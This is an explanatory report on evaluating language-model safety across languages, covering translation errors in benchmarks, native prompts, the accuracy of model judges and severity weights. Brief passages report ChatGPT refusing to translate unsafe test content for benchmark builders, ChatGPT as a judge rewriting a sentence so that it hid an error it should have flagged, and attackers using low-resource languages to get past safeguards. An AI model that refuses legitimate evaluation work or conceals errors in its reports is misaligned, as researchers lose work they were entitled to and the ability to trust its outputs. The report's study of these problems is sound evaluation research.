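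Four other language models marked errors in the translations. The researchers then estimated how much an error lowered the chance of a correct answer, allowing for the language, the test, the model being tested, flaws in the English text, and whether that model had answered correctly in English. Models were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one error, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model got right in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points.

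GPT-5.2 flagged errors in 63% of the translations that the models answered, so the average loss across all of them was about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76). In the same data, the models answered 73% of the questions correctly in English and 59% in translation. Translation errors would therefore explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap. The rest could come from the models being weaker in the other languages, or from translation errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

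This estimate counts a clumsy phrase and a changed diagnosis equally as errors. The labels are also noisy. On a separate sample of 225 translations, the automatic annotators agreed little better than chance on which ones contained any error. This noise puts some good translations in the bad group and some bad ones in the good group, so the true effect is probably larger than the estimate.

Thellmann and colleagues also calculated how the models would have ranked without the errors, and the order hardly changed. A translated test can therefore be fair for choosing between two models, even if it makes both look worse than they are. It is less fair for comparing two languages, because one translation may be much better than the other.

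One of the English questions describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts, and asks about "this patient's condition". The French version begins with *il* ("he") but later uses *cette patiente* ("this female patient"). Breast growth is normal in a 14-year-old girl, but in a teenage boy it needs an explanation, often a temporary hormone imbalance. A model that relies on the word *patiente* may therefore choose an answer that is right for a girl but wrong according to the answer key. The French version also uses *il s'est fait pousser des seins*, which can suggest that he grew them on purpose.

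Another question describes two situations and asks whether each is morally wrong. In English, the third option is "Not wrong, Wrong" and the fourth is "Not wrong, Not wrong". In Slovene, both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno* ("not wrong, not wrong"). The right answer is therefore missing if the third option is correct, and if the fourth is correct, it appears twice and a model can only pick the scored copy by chance.

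Safety prompts have no answer key, so a mistranslation is harder to notice. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a Chinese and English test whose developers first tried translating with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and changed some unsafe answers, so the developers switched to another program.

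A translation that softens a prompt can raise or lower a model's safety score. For example, a translator might turn a request for a poison recipe into a question about the history of poisons, which the model answers helpfully. A judge that checks for dangerous content will mark the answer safe, making the model seem safer in that language, while a judge that checks for a refusal will record harmful compliance.

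### Literal, adapted and native prompts

Even a perfect translation may be a poor test if nobody would ask the question in that language. Ning and colleagues distinguish translated prompts from "transcreated" ones, which adapt the content to the local culture, and from native ones, which speakers of the language wrote themselves. Here is how each might work for a Hindi test of harmful requests:

| Type of prompt | Hindi prompt, put back into English | Effect on comparisons between languages |
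|---|---|---|
| Literal | How can I get someone's Social Security number? | The question is the same in every language, but it concerns an American number that few Hindi speakers have |
| Adapted | How can I get someone's Aadhaar number (an Indian identity number)? | The type of harm is the same, but a model may recognise it more easily in one version |
| Native | How can I find out a job applicant's caste without asking? | The harm is a local one, so there may be no English result to compare it with |

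Adaptation can also break a question. In one maths problem in Thellmann and colleagues' collection, the Danish version changed 2 miles to 3 km. The distances are nearly equal, so the change would be sensible in a story, but here it makes the answer key wrong.

Results from native prompts are the hardest to compare across languages. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of native Hindi prompts and 10% of native Thai ones, the Thai writers may have written harder prompts. Zhang and colleagues could separate the difficulty of a prompt from that of a language only because they used the same prompts in every language. Native prompts can still show which of two models is safer in Hindi, since both models answer the same ones.

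Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them for safety, and found that only eight consisted entirely of native material. Two consisted entirely of translations, two entirely of synthetic text, and 25 mixed these methods. Translation is more common than these counts suggest, because many of the mixed benchmarks start from English. One of them is MultiJail, the set Zhang and colleagues used, which Mustafa and Wu themselves describe as translated from English.

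The boundary between native and mixed is also uncertain. When the second author independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors agreed little on how native the data were (a kappa of only 0.21). They then tightened the definition and applied it to all 37 benchmarks. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and name eight that used only automatic translation and ten that used material written by hand.

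Mustafa and Wu conclude that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. One of their examples is FLAMES, a Chinese test built around Chinese values. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. But the FLAMES prompts were also trickier, so the comparison does not show how much the cultural content contributed. Their Indonesian example is more convincing. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian or in local languages such as Javanese.

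Writing native prompts is slow and expensive. A project on hate speech in 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions, and another paid its writers between $19 and $54 an hour. Native writers also may not represent everyone who speaks the language. About two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic set came from Egypt. Mustafa and Wu recommend combining translated and native prompts and reporting the trade-offs. Evaluators could then use a shared translated set to compare languages and a native set to find local problems.

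### A judge that makes interpreters' mistakes

Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026), in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, tested whether ChatGPT-4o could find interpreters' errors as well as trained people do. They used transcripts of 40 short talks on everyday subjects, interpreted from English into Polish.

Two evaluators with some interpreter training marked the omissions, additions and substitutions, and an experienced conference interpreter advised them. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.86 on a scale from 0 (no errors in common) to 1 (identical lists). ChatGPT did about as well at first. Immediately after it received full instructions, its lists of omissions scored from 0.72 to 0.90 against the evaluators' lists.

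Its performance then fell sharply when it had to repeat the procedure on one text after another. It found on average 35% to 48% of the errors the evaluators had marked, depending on the talk, and none in one text. A customised version with written rules and examples found 60% of the errors in its first text, but later averaged 7% when it worked sentence by sentence and 19% on whole texts.

ChatGPT also made the kinds of error it was supposed to find. It cut the words "in these times" from an English sentence before assessing it, which is an omission. It invented a sentence about the benefits of volunteering, which is an addition. In another case, it replaced an interpreter's shortened Polish sentence with a fuller one of its own, which hides the omission it should have reported.

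ChatGPT also rated severity poorly. One interpreter replaced specific information about type 2 diabetes with a general remark about being in a "risk group". ChatGPT rated this change "no severity" and wrote that the health risk was correctly stated.

These results are a reason for caution about long conversations as much as about model judges. A safety benchmark can send each answer to the judge separately, with the full instructions, which is closer to the conditions where ChatGPT did well. The model tested is also old, and some of the disagreements arose because ChatGPT found a few errors that the evaluators had missed.

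A newer design gives the model less to do. *EviSI* (2026) has DeepSeek-V4-Pro look for errors in simultaneous interpreting, while ordinary code calculates the score from the retained errors. This prevents arithmetic mistakes in the scoring, but an error the model misses still doesn't lower the interpreter's score.

Older automatic scores can have the opposite fault. Ding cites research in which a leading translation metric scored interpreting lower the more it summarised the speech. Such a metric penalises interpreters for leaving out repetition, even though doing so is often good practice.

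### How reliably models grade safety

Judging whether an answer is safe is easier in one respect, because the judge only has to choose a label and does not have to find every error. Recent measurements of how often model judges agree with people still vary widely:

- In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement on whether answers were safe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi.
- *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% across ten languages, on 1,280 examples from models that handle both images and text.
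- *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual people on 3,000 answers and found an average kappa of 0.64.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an international exercise that tested models acting as agents. Judges disagreed with people about 23% of the time for one model and 28% for another.

These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks and measures differ. GPT-4o chose among four labels, including "ambiguous", which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". Kappa rose by only 0.03, to 0.67, when near misses counted as partial agreement. *IndicSafe* suggests from this that many of the disagreements were borderline cases, but the rise is so small that most of the disagreement may have been about something else.

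The amount of text available in a language does not reliably predict how well a model judge will do in it. In another international exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, researchers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that model judges differed most from human experts in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of text online.

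Judges built for safety can fail almost completely in some languages. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard, a program that detects harmful content, scored 78.9% (100% is perfect) in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but 2.3% in Tamil, also spoken there. A test that used WildGuard as its judge would probably have reported hardly any harmful answers in Tamil.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In the exercise with agents, the judges were more lenient than people in most languages. The effect of leniency on a safety score follows from a short formula:

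measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in each. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 10.8% in English (9% + 1.8%) and 7.8% in Telugu (6% + 1.8%), so the model wrongly appears safer in Telugu. Yet the judge correctly labels 97% of the English answers and 94% of the Telugu ones, so an overall agreement above 92% would not rule out this mistake.

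### Remedies and how well they work

Back-translation, or putting a translation back into English, is a common way to check it without knowing the language. It would reveal the error in the Slovene question, because options three and four would both come back as "not wrong, not wrong". It would probably miss the error in the French question, because *cette patiente* would come back as "this patient", which does not show the patient's sex. Back-translation can also give good translations low scores, as in the study of medical documents where professional translations scored lower than Claude's.

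Combining a model's revisions with human review leaves far fewer errors than translation alone, but does not remove them all. Ning and colleagues had a model translate English safety prompts, assess the translations against the needs of a safety test and revise the weak ones. Human annotators then reviewed the results. In samples of the prompts, this process reduced the share with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from human review, which is the expensive step.

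Models can help find translation errors, but they are not ready to replace native reviewers. GPT-5.2, the best automatic annotator that Thellmann and colleagues tested, located 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked. Only one professional marked errors in each language, so nobody knows how much of this gap would also exist between two professionals.

Using several judges could reduce the influence of one judge's blind spots, but researchers rarely do it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual or low-resource work and lists only one that combined several judges' verdicts. Models with similar training may also share a weakness in Telugu, in which case a majority vote would not help.

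Reporting how well human annotators agree shows how far to trust their labels, although it does not correct them. It can also show that a language with few resources has the better data. In a hate speech dataset that Mustafa and Wu discuss, annotators agreed much more in Bodo, a language of north-east India, than in English (a kappa of 0.63 against 0.37). The best detection program also scored higher in Bodo, which the researchers who ran the test attribute partly to data quality.

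If native speakers label a sample of the answers in each language, researchers can also correct the judge's rate by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the Telugu example, this gives (7.8% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%), or 10%, which is the true rate. But a small sample makes the correction imprecise. If native speakers check 100 answers and find 10 harmful ones, of which the judge caught 6, the share of all harmful answers that the judge catches could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. The corrected rate would then range from about 7% to 20%, so a useful correction needs a sample with many more than ten harmful answers in each language.

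## How to weight errors by consequence

Correcting a judge's mistakes makes the count of failures more accurate, but a refused birthday poem still counts as much as a refused question about an overdose. Evaluators can account for the difference by multiplying each error by a severity weight, a number that reflects how much the error matters. People who assess translations and live subtitles have done this for years. However, none of the schemes described here bases its weights on measured harm, so anyone who borrows one for a safety test needs to know where its weights came from.

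### Weights for written translation

Many translation evaluators use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which an EU-funded project called QTLaunchpad introduced in 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts, a catalogue of error types and a scoring method. An evaluator marks each error and assigns it a type, such as omission or addition, and a severity level. Each level has a penalty multiplier, and the score depends on the sum of the penalties, usually divided by the length of the text.

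MQM users set their own multipliers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how much more a major error should count than a minor one. Professional translators marked errors in English–German and Chinese–English news translations produced by machines and by people. The researchers gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. For each weight, they resampled the data and checked whether the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

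A stable ranking is useful, but it does not show that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one. The method may even favour low weights for serious errors, because such errors are often rare and a high weight on a rare event makes the ranking vary more from one sample to the next.

Freitag and colleagues also dropped MQM's "critical" level because its meaning often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. A wrong dose and a plainly ungrammatical sentence can therefore both count as 5. As exceptions to the usual weights, minor punctuation errors count as 0.1, and a segment too garbled for raters to identify separate errors counts as 25.

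*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) kept the critical level and compared several sets of weights on translations of user-generated content. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable rankings. Recent papers use similar weights. *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25, and *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 0 for neutral remarks, 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones.

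Papers disagree on which weights MQM recommends. Freitag and colleagues give the weight for a major error as 10, while the other 2024 paper and *LQM* give it as 5. Those two also disagree on critical errors, with one giving 10 and the other 25. The guidance may have changed over the years, but the phrase "standard MQM weights" is imprecise.

Institutions can weight errors much more harshly. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) gives minor errors a multiplier of 50, major errors 150 and critical errors, which make the text unfit for use, 1,500. This is a ratio of 1:3:30. Evaluators multiply these numbers by a weight for the type of error, divide by the number of characters in the sample and subtract the result, as a percentage, from a maximum of 100 points.

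If the error type has a weight of 1, a sample of 1,500 characters loses 3.3 points for a minor error, 10 for a major error and all 100 for a critical error. A sample of 6,000 characters loses only 25 points for the same critical error, although the consequences for a reader who acts on it are just as serious.

### Weights for live subtitles

Deaf viewers of live television are in a similar position to a patient with an interpreter, because they cannot check the subtitles against the sound. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, describe the NER model, which assesses live subtitles in the speaker's own language:

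accuracy = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100%

N is the number of words in the subtitles, E is the total penalty for editing errors, such as dropping a sentence, and R is the total penalty for errors in recognising the speech. There are three levels of penalty:

| Level | Penalty | What was said | What the subtitle showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: the meaning is still clear | 0.25 | Four people are still missing | For people are still missing |
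| Standard: information is lost | 0.5 | He's a valuable asset | He's a buy you a bull asset |
| Serious: the viewer gets believable misinformation | 1 | Spending is down by 15% | Spending is down by 50% |

Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, trace the levels to comments from deaf viewers. One comment on errors that viewers could easily correct was "I'm deaf, not stupid", and one on the worst errors was "As far as I'm concerned, they are not errors, but lies". These comments explain the order of the levels, but not why the worst errors should weigh exactly four times as much as the easily corrected ones.

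In the NER model, nonsense gets half the penalty of a believable falsehood, whereas Freitag and colleagues penalize a garbled segment most heavily. Each weighting suits its purpose. A garbled translation is useless, so it ranks lowest for quality, but a reader who can see that it is garbled is unlikely to act on it. The NER model's order is therefore usually the better starting point for a safety test.

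An error's type does not determine its severity level. In one of Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's examples, a speaker says that the big question is the US and whether it is about to slip into recession. The subtitle drops "the US and", so the country at risk appears to be the UK. Only three words are missing, but the error is serious because viewers would believe the subtitle. For live subtitles in another language, the same researchers propose the NTR model, which replaces editing errors with translation errors and also has three severity levels.

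Even with these weights, a large number of small errors can decide a comparison. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) compared automatic captions by Google and Microsoft for eight British television clips from 2018. Google's captions had about 28 errors a minute and Microsoft's about 21, but only 20% of Google's errors were standard or serious, against 35% of Microsoft's. That is about 5.6 standard or serious errors a minute for Google and 7.4 for Microsoft.

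The researchers conclude that Google's errors were less likely than Microsoft's to cause comprehension problems, but Microsoft had the higher NER accuracy, 96.0% against 95.5%. Many of Google's extra errors were missing punctuation marks, and three of its eight files had no punctuation at all. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, Google would have scored higher only if standard errors had been weighted four or five times as heavily as minor ones, instead of twice as heavily.

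### How Ding's ratio affects the ranking

The score that Ding used to compare machine and human interpreting has only two levels:

score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

Ding informally asked ten working interpreters how many minor errors would do as much damage to communication as one major error. The median and most common answer was five. Ding notes that Freitag and colleagues had arrived at the same ratio, but they did so by looking for stable rankings rather than asking about damage, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

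| Scheme | Minor : major : critical | Where the ratio came from |
|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 : 5 | A test of how stable and distinct the rankings were |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 1 : 5 : 10 | MQM, then a test of how stable the rankings were |
| *LQM* | 1 : 5 : 25 | MQM |
| European Parliament | 1 : 3 : 30 | The institution's own rules |
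| NER model | 1 : 2 : 4 (minor, standard, serious) | Levels from deaf viewers' comments |
| Ding | 1 : 5 | Ten interpreters' estimates |

On the second part of Rishi Sunak's speech, System B made 5 major and 10 minor errors and scored 7.0. One of the eight best interpreters, whom Ding calls Human 001, scored slightly worse, at 7.6. Ding lists three major errors for this interpreter, all omissions. If those were the only major errors, the interpreter also made 23 minor ones, because 3 + (23 ÷ 5) = 7.6.

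| Minor errors equal to one major error | System B | Human 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Minor errors ignored | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The machine scores better than the person at Ding's ratio of 5:1 but worse at any ratio above 6.5:1, so the person would have scored better if the ten interpreters had typically answered "seven".

The count of 23 minor errors is inferred, because Ding's table does not cover every type of error. Human 001 may have also made one major addition error, in which case the score implies 4 major and 18 minor errors. The order would then change at 8:1, and the person would still have the better score at 10:1, 5.8 against 6.0. Ding's supplement is consistent with both counts. System B beats 21 of the 26 people at 5:1 but only 18 at 10:1, and three of the eight best interpreters scored just behind it at 5:1.

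Changing the ratio does not always change the result. System B did so poorly on the first part of the interview with Dario Amodei that it beat just three of the 26 people at 3:1, 5:1 and 10:1, and also when only major errors counted.

Weights also affect how large the quality gap between two languages appears. In the data from Liu and colleagues, Cantonese translations had more than three times as many errors per sentence as Mandarin ones. If a major error counts as five minor ones, the Cantonese penalty is 2.1 times the Mandarin one. If it counts as 25, the ratio falls to 1.5.

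### A formula for expected harm

A weight based on consequences would have to combine several things that a single ratio leaves mixed together. The following formula is a proposal that nobody has tested:

expected harm = sum, over all types of error, of n × p × s × u

| Term | Meaning | Evidence from clinics |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of errors of this type | Counts from recorded visits |
| p | Chance that an error alters a decision, if nobody notices it | Doctors' estimates from transcripts, mixed with s |
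| s | Severity of the result | The same estimates, mixed with p |
| u | Chance that nobody notices the error in time | Not measured |

In the study by Nápoles and colleagues, doctors gave each error a single grade that covers both p and s. Multiplying the study's share of serious errors by a separate severity would therefore count severity twice. It is safer to use the share in place of p and s together. A substitution would then weigh 2.2 times as much as an omission (13.0% ÷ 6.0%), although part of that difference may come from the looser definition of an omission.

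The evidence for u is only indirect. Clinicians' ratings of their interpreters hardly reflected how accurate the interpreters were. This suggests that many errors went unnoticed, but it doesn't show how many or which types were easiest to miss. Researchers could measure u by planting errors in translated instructions and recording how often readers question them.

An invented example shows how much depends on this missing term. Suppose that one translation system changes 2 doses and another garbles 20. In both cases, an unnoticed error has a 50% chance of altering what a patient takes, and the resulting harm has a severity of 100. Patients fail to notice 90% of the changed doses but only 5% of the garbled ones:

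- **Changed doses:** 2 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.90 = 90
- **Garbled doses:** 20 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.05 = 50

The system that makes a tenth as many errors is more dangerous. But if patients failed to notice 10% of the garbled doses instead of 5%, the second total would be 100 and the other system would be more dangerous.

For refusals and unusable answers, u should be the chance that the person doesn't find a good answer in time. People always notice a refusal, so without this change u would be 0 and the formula would treat every refusal as harmless, even when the person couldn't get an answer elsewhere in time.

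Harmful compliance needs a different adjustment because the user wanted the answer and the victim is usually someone else. The user has no mistake to notice, so u should be 1. The chance that the answer changes an outcome then depends on how much it adds to what the user could already do.

The error count also has to reflect real use. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are harmful, but only one in every 1,000 real requests is. Harmful requests are then 500 times as common in the benchmark as in real use, so its raw count would greatly exaggerate harmful compliance compared with refusals of ordinary questions. Evaluators can correct for this by multiplying the failure rate for each type of request by the number of such requests they expect in, say, a million conversations.

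### Two invented models

Two imaginary models have answered the same 1,000 prompts in a low-resource language. The numbers below are invented, and a lower total is better. The weights are for harmful compliance, refusals of urgent questions and unusable answers, in that order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliances | 10 | 30 |
| Urgent questions refused | 20 | 30 |
| Unusable answers | 150 | 40 |
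| Total with equal weights | 180 | 100 |
| Total with weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 220 | 190 |
| Total with weights of 10, 5 and 1 | 350 | 490 |

Model B scores better with equal or mild weights, but model A scores better once harmful compliance counts ten times as much as an unusable answer. The mild and tenfold weights rank the failures in the same order of seriousness, so people who agree on that order could still choose different models.

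It is possible to work out exactly where the result changes. Model A has 20 fewer harmful compliances, 10 fewer refusals and 110 more unusable answers. If an unusable answer counts as 1, a harmful compliance as c and a refused urgent question as r, model A is better when:

20c + 10r > 110, or 2c + r > 11

If an unusable answer has a weight of 1, model A wins when twice the weight of a harmful compliance plus the weight of a refusal is more than 11. Weights of 3 for a harmful compliance and 2 for a refusal give 8, so model B wins. Weights of 10 and 5 give 25, so model A wins easily. At 4 and 3, the models tie with 250 points each. A hospital that can't decide whether a harmful compliance is 10 or 20 times as bad as an unusable answer can therefore still choose model A. A hospital that gives refusals a weight of 2 but can't decide between 3 and 5 for harmful compliances can't choose on this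 evidence, because model B wins at 3 and model A wins at 5.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count unusable answers to harmful requests, where gibberish hurts nobody on that occasion. If 100 of model A's 150 unusable answers were of this kind and counted as 0, its total with weights of 3, 2 and 1 would fall from 220 to 120, well below model B's 190. But this would give model A credit for failing to understand the requests.

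### Objections to weighting

Any set of weights contains value judgements, and a single total hides them. A reader who sees only "350 against 490" may not realise that someone decided one harmful compliance was as bad as two refused urgent questions. This is a good reason to publish the weights, along with the values at which the result would change. It is a weaker reason to avoid weights, because counting every error equally is also a value judgement. It treats a refused poem as seriously as a refused question about an overdose.

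Weights that suit one setting can be wrong in another. Transius, a research centre at the University of Geneva, has a framework for assessing translation in which the penalty for an error depends on the context and the purpose of the text. A punctuation error may be insignificant in one passage and critical in another. Lommel and colleagues also note that the importance of errors varies within a text.

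Pym adds that even a mistake in an unimportant passage can matter, because someone can use it to attack the translator's credibility. Similarly, if an interpreter confuses a gate with a door, someone can use the mistake to attack an asylum applicant's credibility. Evaluators can answer much of this objection by setting weights separately for each use and grading each error in context, instead of giving every omission the same weight. However, scores for a clinic and a court are then no longer comparable.

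Adding up penalties also means that a translation with a fatal error can outscore one with many minor errors. *LQM* subtracts the total penalty per 100 words from 100. A 1,000-word leaflet with one critical error, such as a deadly dose, would score 97.5, while a leaflet of the same length with only 30 minor errors would score 97.0.

Raising the weight of a critical error from 25 to 50 would put these two leaflets in the right order, but a leaflet with 60 minor errors would still rank below the deadly one. With any finite weight, enough minor errors will outweigh a critical one. Whether this matters depends on the error. Most people would agree that some number of awkward sentences is worse than one misleading sentence, but they might not agree that any number is worse than a death.

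The rarest errors usually get the largest weights, which makes the total less reliable. If failures occur independently, chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, so model A's 10 harmful compliances could easily have been 7 or 13. At a weight of 10, a difference of three cases changes the total by 30 points.

| Weights | Better model | Lead | Approximate 95% range for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
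| Equal | B | 80 | 47 to 113 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | B | 30 | −24 to 84 |
| 10, 5 and 1 | A | 140 | −5 to 285 |

The unweighted lead is clear, but it is a less useful measure. Both weighted leads could be due to chance, even the 140-point one, which looks large. The usual remedy is a bigger sample. With four times as many prompts and the same failure rates, the range for model A's lead with weights of 10, 5 and 1 would lie entirely above zero. Lommel and colleagues similarly warn that a translation quality score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, to have low variability.

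### Single scores, separate results and fixed limits

A single score is most useful to someone who has to choose one model and can accept trade-offs between failures. But in its July 2026 brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends reporting how much the raters disagreed and giving separate results for each language, type of harm and method of eliciting answers, and for each dialect or script where relevant.

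An average over languages is particularly misleading for deliberate misuse. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in nine languages and 30% in a tenth, its average is 3.9%, but an attacker with a translation program will choose the tenth language. The risk of misuse therefore depends mostly on the worst language. Patients cannot switch languages as easily, so each community needs the medical error results for its own language.

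The Forum also distinguishes between breaking a developer's policy and giving real help. For these subjects, it wants evaluators to measure uplift, meaning how much more a user can do with the model than without it. Uplift can differ between languages, because the same information may be easy to find online in one and hard to find in another. It can also differ between countries, because an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may help an attacker considerably in a country with few controls on dangerous materials.

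Reporting each outcome separately avoids hidden trade-offs but leaves the reader to choose between models. A table with four outcomes in 40 languages has 160 numbers, and a reader who scans it for the better model will weight the outcomes anyway, probably without noticing.

A fixed limit is a failure rate that a model must not exceed, however well it does otherwise. A hospital might reject any model with more than 15 harmful compliances per 1,000 prompts, which would exclude model B however the hospital weighted other errors. If it also rejected any model with more than 100 unusable answers, it would exclude model A too and use neither. Comparing weighted scores would never rule out both models, because one always has the lower total.

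A limit on a total score can be too loose. The NER model requires an accuracy of 98%, and subtitles of 1,000 words with 20 serious errors score exactly that. Twenty believable falsehoods would therefore pass if the subtitles were judged on accuracy rate alone. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker avoid this by adding an overall written assessment, which takes precedence when it disagrees with the accuracy rate.

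Rare failures are also a problem for limits. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a fatal error in fewer than one of every 1,000 answers, evaluators need about 3,000 answers with no fatal errors (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would need that many in every language, checked by people who can read it. A strict limit is therefore hard to verify for most low-resource languages.

The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for some and a safety floor for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages when testing for ways around a model's safeguards, since attackers can use any language.

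Combining the methods is probably most practical. Evaluators would first exclude models that exceed a limit on the most serious failures, then compare the rest using published weights, and report the separate results beside the total. This keeps a deadly error from being hidden among minor ones, such as misplaced commas, while still letting evaluators choose between two models that both refuse too much.

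### Who should choose the weights

Ding asked interpreters how much an error matters, and Nápoles and colleagues relied on doctors. Neither interpreters nor doctors bear the consequences when a patient misunderstands a dose. Deaf viewers' comments shaped the severity levels in the NER model, which rates believable falsehoods as more serious than nonsense. Without those comments, specialists in language quality might well have chosen the opposite order, as Freitag and colleagues did for translation.

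Speakers of a language are best placed to judge how serious a model's failures in that language are. They know whether the language has other sources of advice, how long it takes to reach a clinic, and whether a garbled answer is a nuisance or leaves someone with nowhere else to ask. A refused medical question may deserve a much higher weight in a village without a doctor than in a city with a telephone helpline in the same language.

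Speakers' judgement is less decisive for harmful compliance, because the victims of an attack may not speak the language. Speakers also cannot easily say how harmful an undetected error would be, because they do not notice it. It would be sensible for clinicians and security specialists to estimate the chance and size of the harm, and for the people affected to say how the harms compare. Pym similarly argues that clients, editors and others manage the risks of translation together with the translator.

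Ding's question to interpreters would work with patients too. Researchers could ask a hundred Hausa speakers how many unusable answers would be as bad as one refusal to answer a question about a sick child. They should report the spread of the responses as well as the median, since a community is unlikely to agree. A refugee and a tourist who both speak Farsi, for example, would probably give very different weights to an answer that sends them to the Iranian embassy.

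Recruiting speakers to grade errors does not by itself let them decide how much each error counts. Liu and colleagues had native speakers grade the errors in Mandarin and Cantonese, and refined the guidelines after several rounds of practice. But they adapted their definition of a major error, a significant change in meaning, from existing frameworks. A community that cared more about respectful forms of address would have needed to change that definition.

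Local weights make languages harder to compare. If Hausa speakers give refusals a weight of 8 and Polish speakers give them 3, a higher total in Hausa may reflect only the difference in weights. Evaluators could publish one total with common weights for comparing languages and another with local weights for choosing a model within a language. They should fix both sets of weights before they see the results, because Model B's developer would otherwise have a reason to prefer 3, 2 and 1.
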